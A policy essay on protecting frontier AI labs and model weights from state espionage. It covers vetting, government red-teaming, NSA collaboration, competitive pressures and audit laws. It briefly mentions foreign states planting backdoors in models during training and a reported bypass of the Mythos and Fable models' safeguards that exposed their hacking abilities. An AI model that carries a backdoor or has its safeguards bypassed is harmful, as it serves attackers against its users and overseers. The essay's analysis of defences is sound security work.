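Under the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form the US government uses for clearances, and the lab repeats the screening every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. But the lab can check the answers only against records that a private employer may lawfully see. The standard calls such vetting "inherently limited" and suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

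Mitch and colleagues describe what a government could offer:

- A full security clearance, with continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases. This is the most thorough option, but only US citizens are eligible.
- A tailored investigation without a clearance, for example into links with foreign intelligence services. This could cover foreign staff, but the investigating agency would need new legal authority.
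- A name check, in which the lab submits a name and gets back a pass or a fail. Chemical plants once had to check staff against a terrorism watchlist in a similar way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

All of these are slow or incomplete. The agency that handles clearances already has a large backlog, and databases of spies and terrorists won't reveal an employee who is merely careless or short of money.

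Even much better vetting might not keep spies out. If a foreign service sends five applicants and the lab's own vetting has a 20% chance of catching each one, at least one is almost certain to get through. If government records raise the chance of catching each to 60%, there is still a 92% chance that at least one gets through, and even at 90% there is a 41% chance. These figures assume that catching one applicant doesn't affect the chance of catching the others, although it should make the lab look harder at them. Government vetting is worth having, but a lab also has to limit what any one employee can take, and it can do that without a government.

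**Testing.** The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network to test it. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues. A lab could pay a commercial team to stay for eight months, but only a state can offer secret knowledge of how Chinese or Russian hackers work, which some government teams use in their tests. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test the most important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' logins.

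The government may not have enough testers to do this. Military red teams have chronic staffing problems, and CISA lost some of its testers in 2025. An agency that spies abroad also has a reason to hold back its best methods, because once it shows a lab a flaw, the flaw may get fixed everywhere.

The need for classified shielding rules is the weakest of the listed reasons for involving a government. The SL5 draft links to copies of two government shielding specifications on public websites, although the public version of one omits some of the limits on emissions. A lab can also hire builders who have made SCIFs, and can measure how well the shielding works.

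Anti-tamper hardware is a better example of something a lab can't buy. Nevo says the US government has kept some of this technology from industry because it is sensitive, and proposes paying to transfer it. Labs can get general expertise by hiring former officials. A former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the SL5 draft, for example. But former officials can't bring current secrets.

Only a government can punish attackers with arrests, sanctions or retaliation. An American lab that hacked its attacker in return would probably be breaking the law. It isn't clear how much punishment deters states, though. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Chinese hacking continued.

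I think the second premise is about half right. RAND's 2026 design for running finished models at SL5 relies on proven technology, so a company could presumably buy most of the building and equipment. Much of what it can't buy is information that governments already have and could share without running the lab.

### The NSA's work with the labs

Some of this help has already started. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the passages Lotz quotes, the NSA confirms the threat but doesn't name a country or explain what it does for the labs. Its AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, already offers defence contractors threat intelligence and penetration tests.

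The NSA was also responding to reports that it was holding the labs back. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the labs to pause this work. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

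The NSA denied "slowing down advances in technology" but didn't say whether it had asked for a pause, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026).

If VandeHei's account is right, labs have a selfish reason to want better security, because a government that doubts a lab can keep a discovery secret may ask it to stop making discoveries.

Government help can also come with government control. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, describes rules the NSA was reportedly considering that would require researchers to have government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the agency the first look at significant code-breaking results. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for what it finds inside a lab. A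 lab that lets in NSA testers should agree with the agency in writing on what they may take away.

### Why no lab wants to go first

SL5 costs money, and its isolated networks, slow approvals and strict separation of staff also delay research. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and SL5 makes its research 25% slower. The lab would lose a quarter of a month of its lead every month, and the whole lead in two years. Its executives can foresee this loss, whereas a theft might never happen or might never be discovered.

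Much of the harm from a theft also falls on people outside the lab. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants backdoors in an AI system for use in a war, but the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL5 costs a lab $5 billion a year in lost business and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 30 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. SL5 would then save the lab an average of $3 billion a year, which is less than it costs, but would save society as a whole $12 billion.

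The labs' own policies support this premise. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI and Anthropic each reserved the right to lower their protections if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, though they promised to be open about it. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic said a future standard would protect its models from states, but it hadn't yet written it.

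Labs also can't easily check each other's security, so a lab that adopted SL5 would have trouble proving it to its rivals, and they would have the same trouble if they followed. Independent audits could partly solve this. If the labs trusted the results, each could promise to adopt SL5 if the others did, even without a law requiring it. Such an agreement might raise antitrust problems, and any lab could still withdraw.

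The claim that no lab will act alone is probably too strong. A lab could keep only its best internal model at SL5, or a government customer might pay for the extra security. Preparing for SL5 also slows a lab much less than putting it into effect. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have already helped with the SL5 draft. The claim is most convincing for a whole company that would have to work at SL5 every day for years.

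An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, however. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could give foreign competitors an advantage. Whether such rules are still worthwhile depends on how much they slow the labs, how large the labs' lead is, and how much they reduce the risk of theft. If SL5 slows research by a share *s*, it costs 12*s* months of the lead each year. A theft costs the whole lead of *L* months at once. SL5 therefore protects the lead, on average, if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than

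12*s* / *L*

With a slowdown of 20%, the break-even point is 30 percentage points a year for a lab with a lead of eight months, and 15 for a lab with a lead of 16 months. The calculation leaves out sabotage and assumes that a thief can use the model as well as the lab can. But it shows that SL5 becomes easier to justify as a lab gets further ahead.

### Governments lose secrets too

In November 2026, Nextgov reported that someone had hacked an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The breach seems to be a reason to doubt that these agencies could protect a lab's systems.

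A break-in to an unclassified system is weak evidence about how well a government guards its best secrets, but the NSA's losses are stronger evidence. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took large numbers of classified documents from the agency in 2013. A few years later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, and attackers used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017.

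A government agency that has lost its own secrets can still warn a lab about a planned attack or find a hole in the lab's network. The objection is much stronger against handing models or personal files to a government. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A foreign service could use similar files on AI researchers, listing their debts and relatives abroad, to choose whom to approach. That risk is a good reason to prefer name checks, which create much less new data, for all but the most sensitive jobs.

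### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that protects a lab may also want things from it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

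After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon issued a designation under each of two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

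On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Secretary had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Defenders of government involvement can reply that the dispute was about how the military could use a product, not about protecting a lab from spies. Anthropic also wouldn't have avoided the dispute by refusing government help with security, since the Pentagon already had the power to designate the company.

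I don't find this reply very reassuring. The Pentagon applied a security label, "supply-chain risk", after a disagreement over contract terms. SL5 could give officials more ways to use security powers in such disputes. If a lab's engineers needed government clearances to enter their own data centre, an official could stop the lab's work by withdrawing them. To reduce this risk, the agency that vets staff and approves buildings should be separate from the ones that buy models. It should also have to give reasons for its decisions and allow a quick appeal. The split between the two courts suggests that a lab can't count on judges to fix the problem afterwards.

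### Would theft still matter?

If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, stealing a model may not be worth a billion dollars to a state, and SL5 may not be worth its cost.

This is a good argument about many of the models labs sell today. It is weaker for the case the SL5 Task Force has in mind, a lab whose internal models do most of its research. Such a lab might stop releasing its best models, and the gap between those and the best open models could grow. Even if the gap stayed at eight months, it would represent more progress. If automated research doubled the pace, eight months would bring as much progress as 16 months do now.

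Open-weight models also do not prevent sabotage. A state that wants to plant a backdoor in a model used by American banks has to get into the lab that makes it, no matter how good the open-weight alternatives are.

### Could AI do the defending?

AI can already find software flaws faster than people can, and it may eventually fix most of them before attackers exploit them. A lab has early access to its own best models, so it might become better defended than the government agencies offering to help it.

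If that happens, it will remove much of the need for government help with hacking. But a lab still won't have a foreign agency's list of agents, because a model can't look up records its owner doesn't have. Nor will the lab have the right to arrest anyone. AI can help design tamper-resistant chips and shielded buildings, but manufacturing the chips and constructing the buildings will still take time.

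A lab that expects AI to solve its software problems should therefore start with buildings, chips and agreements with governments. It may also need government help in the meantime if attackers adopt new tools first.

### What the public wouldn't see

A lab that works like an intelligence agency may also become as secretive as one. Fewer outsiders would see its most capable models, and employees with clearances could go to prison for revealing classified information, even about a danger to the public.

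Some of this secrecy may already exist. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though the article praises the government's handling of the encryption discoveries as smart and proactive. Outsiders can't judge those decisions because they don't know which models the government stopped or why.

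A lab could keep its weights, methods and detailed weaknesses secret and still publish what its models can do, which dangerous behaviour it has seen, and how many incidents it has had. Employees would need a legal way to report dangers to someone outside both the lab and the agency that protects it, such as a congressional committee with the right clearances. An agency under pressure usually finds it easier to classify too much than too little, so the law would have to specify what must stay public.

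### Help, rules and ownership

People often run together three conclusions that need different premises.

| Conclusion | What the government would do | What supports it | What counts most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government help | Share intelligence, vet staff and test defences | States have special powers, and companies can't buy some of the defences | Help can bring control, and agencies may lack the staff |
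| Government rules | Require all leading labs to meet a standard | Security slows a lab, and much of the harm from theft falls on others | Foreign rivals stay free, and officials could abuse the rules |
| Government ownership | Own the secure buildings, or the AI project itself | Nothing in the argument alone | Governments lose secrets too, and it concentrates power |

The strongest argument is that labs need government help, and it holds whether or not they are competing. Even a single lab with no rivals would lack access to secret intelligence and the power to make arrests.

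The case for rules depends on how much security hurts a lab's ability to compete. If SL5 became cheap, or if labs could verify each other's security through audits, there would be less need for a law. Government help wouldn't replace rules while SL5 stays expensive, because a lab can accept every warning the NSA offers and still decide that isolating its network would cost too much. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security but also most burdensome for the industry, and voluntary cooperation lowest for security.

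Rules without government help could also fail. If a law required SL5 by 2028, labs would need vetting that no private employer can do, so they would have to break the law, stop work, or persuade a regulator to accept something weaker. The last seems most likely.

The case for government ownership needs a further premise, such as that companies can't afford the buildings, or that nobody can trust a private company with such a powerful technology. Nevo relies on something like the first premise. In Nevo's plan, the government would own full-scale SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Companies could stay private even if they had to use a government building for their most sensitive work.

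Belfield goes further and outlines a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate than separate projects, and more secure because the work would move into facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield also argues that soon only the richest companies and states may be able to afford these training runs, though a handful of companies have kept paying for them so far.

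Government ownership also doesn't guarantee security. The US government ran the project that built the first atomic bomb and protected it with guards, censorship and remote sites. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A single AI project would be easier to guard because more of the best work would be in one place, but one successful spy could also take much more.

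## Laws and programmes that could require security audits

As of December 2026, very few outsiders can demand proof that a lab's models are hard to steal. The European Union's AI Office can ask labs for documents and evaluate their models. California's attorney general can sue a lab that breaks its own published promises. US federal agencies can set conditions when they buy a model, but no federal law requires a lab to let an auditor examine its security. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

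Lawmakers have proposed much more. How well any of these rules would protect against espionage depends partly on whether it covers the lab or only its models, whether an outsider checks compliance, and whether it names foreign states among the attackers a lab must defend against. A rule that covers only models can still be useful, but a lab could comply with it while keeping the weights on a badly protected server.

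### Four ways to make labs comply

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security at nuclear plants, chemical sites, power companies, hospitals, card-payment firms and government contractors. They then designed four approaches for AI labs and rated each one.

| Approach | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and a regulator inspects and punishes | High | High | High |
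| Authorisation for federal use | Agencies buy only from labs that pass an assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Labs agree on a standard, and outside auditors check those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | The government offers intelligence, testing and vetting, and labs take what they want | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements. There was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to show which existing approach works best.

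If standards were enforced, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort labs by the computing power they use for training. A lab that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to write a plan for withstanding attacks by states, and government testers would attack its systems. A lab below 10^23 would only have to register its models and certify itself. Fines would start at $100,000 for faults such as missing documents. A systemic failure would bring an immediate fine of $10 million and perhaps $5 million more each day, up to a cap of about 2% of yearly revenue.

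For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the fines would be capped at $1 billion, a total they would reach after about 200 days. If meeting the standard cost more than that, the lab would save money by paying the fines. The regulator's power to halt a training run would therefore probably matter more than the fines.

Even this strictest approach aims only at SL3 and SL4. Authorisation for federal use is a milder approach, but it would require SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. It would require SL4 for law enforcement and critical infrastructure data, and a lower level for data such as personnel records. No lab that outsiders have examined would currently qualify above the lowest of these three tiers. Agencies would have to stop using the best models for secret work or waive the rule, and the military wants these models badly enough that waivers would be hard to resist.

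Federal buying rules also have a gap. Agencies can use some labs' models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that a lab can sell this way without applying the full set of controls where it develops the models. A spy who couldn't tamper with the government's copy could still plant a backdoor in the model during training, months before the government received it.

Of the three approaches that set a standard, industry certification puts the least pressure on labs, because they can decline to join. Lawmakers could strengthen it by giving certified labs some protection from lawsuits. The power industry's experience suggests that voluntary standards may at least be a useful start. Its association wrote reliability and security standards that some companies didn't fully follow, and in 2005 Congress gave the association the power to penalise those companies.

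### Lessons from reactors, contractors and hospitals

American nuclear plants need a licence to operate, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. Operators report performance figures and security events to the commission. It sends inspectors mainly to plants with repeated or serious problems, and it publishes the penalties it imposes.

The licence would be a safer model for a regulator of AI labs than the commission's method of choosing whom to inspect. Labs with poor logs detect fewer incidents and so report fewer, which means that inspectors who chose labs by their reports would tend to miss the careless ones. At a minimum, inspectors should choose some of their visits at random.

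The Pentagon's experience with its contractors is the best argument for outside checks. It used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found companies that didn't require multifactor authentication, managed known software flaws badly and protected sensitive information poorly. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. US health officials had a similar experience after years of relying on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves.

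The health regulator has been understaffed. It oversees more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000. With 60 investigators, a regulator overseeing ten AI labs could assign six to each. The small number of labs makes thorough audits much more practical than in most industries, although few investigators know how to examine a cluster of AI accelerators.

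### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. This covers much of the lab, including the servers that hold the weights. The word "adequate" is vague, but the voluntary code of practice partly clarifies it.

Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped that requirement. The code exempts models weaker than one anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from them.

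OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, a proposal for US rules, lists American companies' signatures on the code as one of the existing foundations. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirement in some other way.

The AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model, and it can bring in independent experts to help. It doesn't have to do so every year, and evaluating a model is different from inspecting a building. The code requires companies to write down a threat model, which most rules don't. But a company that expects no attacks by states can leave them out of its threat model, and the AI Office would have to argue that the company was wrong.

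### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds four recurring measures, none of which is an outside audit. The measures require developers to write a safety and security framework, publish it, assess their models' dangerous abilities and reduce the risks.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest of them must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they keep "internal or external parties" from altering or taking unreleased weights. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The law doesn't mention states as attackers, and no auditor routinely checks whether the framework is accurate.

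New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs and read what they publish.

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

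The auditors will check whether each company follows its own framework, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. They will not evaluate the framework itself, so vague promises are safer for a lab than precise ones. One lab might promise that two people approve every access to the weights, and the auditor might find three exceptions among 900 requests. Another might promise "appropriate protection", and the auditor would find nothing to fault. The first lab may well be more secure, but only it risks a fine, so its lawyers will want to cut the promise from next year's framework.

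The Illinois audits should still catch labs that publish precise commitments and ignore them. To catch labs whose commitments are vague, the state would have to set minimum requirements for the security section of the framework. For example, it could require each lab to name the class of attacker it defends against and to commit to a yearly security test that uses a stand-in for the model weights.

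### What Washington has asked for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring how good the leading models are at hacking, and to decide which models the framework covers. It also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

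The order mainly concerns what a model can do, so an agency could measure the model's hacking ability precisely without learning who can copy it. Outsiders also can't check much of the framework, because the administration hadn't published it as of October. That month, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who could read it, and called it a "de facto" licensing system. Five Democratic senators had already complained about opaque standards in August (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

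Representative Josh Gottheimer said on the day of the order's release that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). In September, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

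The bill would require an outside check, but again of the model rather than of the lab's security. If the NSA found that a model was extremely good at breaking into computers, that ability would also give foreign spies a reason to want it, but the lab could leave its defences unchanged. The review would take place before release, so a model that a lab kept for internal research might never be reviewed.

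The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to examining the lab. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license and oversee independent verifiers, and very large developers would face requirements that include reporting catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Developers that break the reporting rules could be fined $1 million per violation per day, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Mills found in September that none of the main federal AI bills had reached a floor vote.

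Two narrower proposals deal directly with theft:

- One House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young want the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign adversaries, as Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* sets out. PYMNTS reports that it would cover model weights, insiders, network access and counterintelligence.

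The Kelly–Young bill addresses the right subject and attackers, but it only asks the NSA to write guidance and doesn't require anyone to check whether labs follow it.

Some proposals would station outside evaluators in the labs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government define hazard levels, as it does for nuclear facilities, and place examiners in the companies, as it does at large banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. Resident examiners would notice changes that a yearly auditor misses. They would also work daily with the people they judge, so an agency should rotate them between labs every year or two. Congress would have to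 specify that their job includes protection against spies, because an expert on dangerous model behaviour may know nothing about physical security or stolen logins.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it covers | Who checks | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force | The model and its infrastructure | The AI Office, when it chooses | Each company decides |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published practices for securing weights | No routine outside auditor | Not named |
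| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as California | A state office | Not named |
| Illinois act | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Whether a lab follows its own framework | An independent auditor every year | Only if the lab names them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Mainly the model's hacking ability | Federal agencies | Not the focus |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | The model's use for attacks and weapons | The NSA | Not the focus |
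| Kelly–Young bill | Bill | The lab's defences | Nobody | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Models and work inside labs | Outside testers and resident evaluators | Depends on the legislation |

Campaigners for stricter rules also tend to focus on models. In September a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for government-set standards. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), says "auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Around the same time, senators were discussing a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty could also cover a lab's own security if the secretary decided that reasonable steps include keeping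 spies out.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering the Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mills reports that Anthropic needed a licence to transfer the models even to its foreign employees inside the United States. US export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

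Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

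The letter did little to protect the models from theft, although officials acted to protect national security. It restricted who could legally receive a model, which wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing one. An American engineer with a gambling debt could still reach the weights, while a Canadian colleague who maintained the alarms might have had to stop work. The letter didn't require anyone to check the locks or the limits on outgoing data. It could also have made outside checks harder, because sending the models to a foreign evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would presumably have needed a licence.

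Defenders of the letter can say that it addressed a danger other than theft. If anyone with an account could unlock a model that finds zero-days, a foreign state didn't need to steal it, and restricting access was the fastest remedy. That fairly defends acting quickly, but it is a poor reason to restrict access by nationality, because American criminals could have used the same method and the restriction also forced Anthropic to cut off every honest customer.

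The episode accidentally tested a control that every lab should have, the ability to cut off a defined group of users or staff within hours, such as everyone at a contractor that a spy has infiltrated. Anthropic had to switch off two whole models instead. Cutting off users by nationality is unusually hard because companies don't normally record it for every customer, but an auditor could ask the lab to test the control on a group it can identify.

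Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The letter shows that officials can stop a lab from sharing a model within a day, without a new law. They have no comparable power to make the lab protect the model better.

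### The case against compulsory audits

Audits are a greater financial burden for small companies than for large ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more. A cost of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year, but 5% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Mitch and colleagues found that many small companies, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the Pentagon's security rules as a serious barrier, and some give up on defence work. A large lab might welcome strict audits because they keep smaller rivals out.

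Most of the proposals use a threshold to spare small companies. California's is based on the number of calculations used in training, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its verifiers for very large developers. Thresholds protect ordinary start-ups well, but they work less well for a small company that distils a strong model, because its weights may be worth stealing even though its training run was small. Such a company could face a short list of basic requirements and get the kind of free help that the government already offers to small defence contractors.

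A more serious worry is that companies will focus on satisfying auditors rather than stopping attackers. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. If a rule requires a lab to log every access to its weights, the lab can comply with logs that nobody reads. Staff who spend a month collecting screenshots for an auditor also have a month less to fix security problems.

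Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, they could require a lab to stop testers with a stolen employee login from getting a stand-in file out of its network. A lab couldn't pass that test with paperwork. But results are harder to judge than compliance with a checklist. One security manager in the study preferred detailed rules for classified work because they left no doubt about what to do. Mitch and colleagues suggest fixed rules for the basics and required results for the rest. This seems right, since basic tasks such as closing former employees' accounts don't need new methods.

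Rules can also become outdated. The government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and the legal authority for the whole chemical security programme expired in 2023. An industry body can revise its standards faster, but it may make them weaker. Federal reviewers found, for example, that the power industry's standards left out some of the government's recommended practices. Congress could require AI labs by law to withstand a certain class of attacker and let a technical body update the list of controls several times a year.

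Any compulsory check also depends on the people who carry it out. One proposal would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before each release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity, and that CAISI couldn't block a release anyway. Without a deadline, though, a slow agency could hold up a model for months. When the government's programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

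These concerns justify designing audits carefully, but the poor record of self-certification is a strong reason to have them. AI labs are under more pressure to move fast than most defence contractors, so critics would need to explain why labs would be more honest or careful than those contractors when nobody checks.

Most regulators give a company time to fix problems after a failed audit before they punish it. Mitch and colleagues suggest 30 days for a critical failure at a lab, which is far too long if someone could use the flaw to copy the model's weights in an afternoon. A rule for labs should therefore require them to take exposed copies of the weights offline the same day and allow 30 days for the permanent repair.
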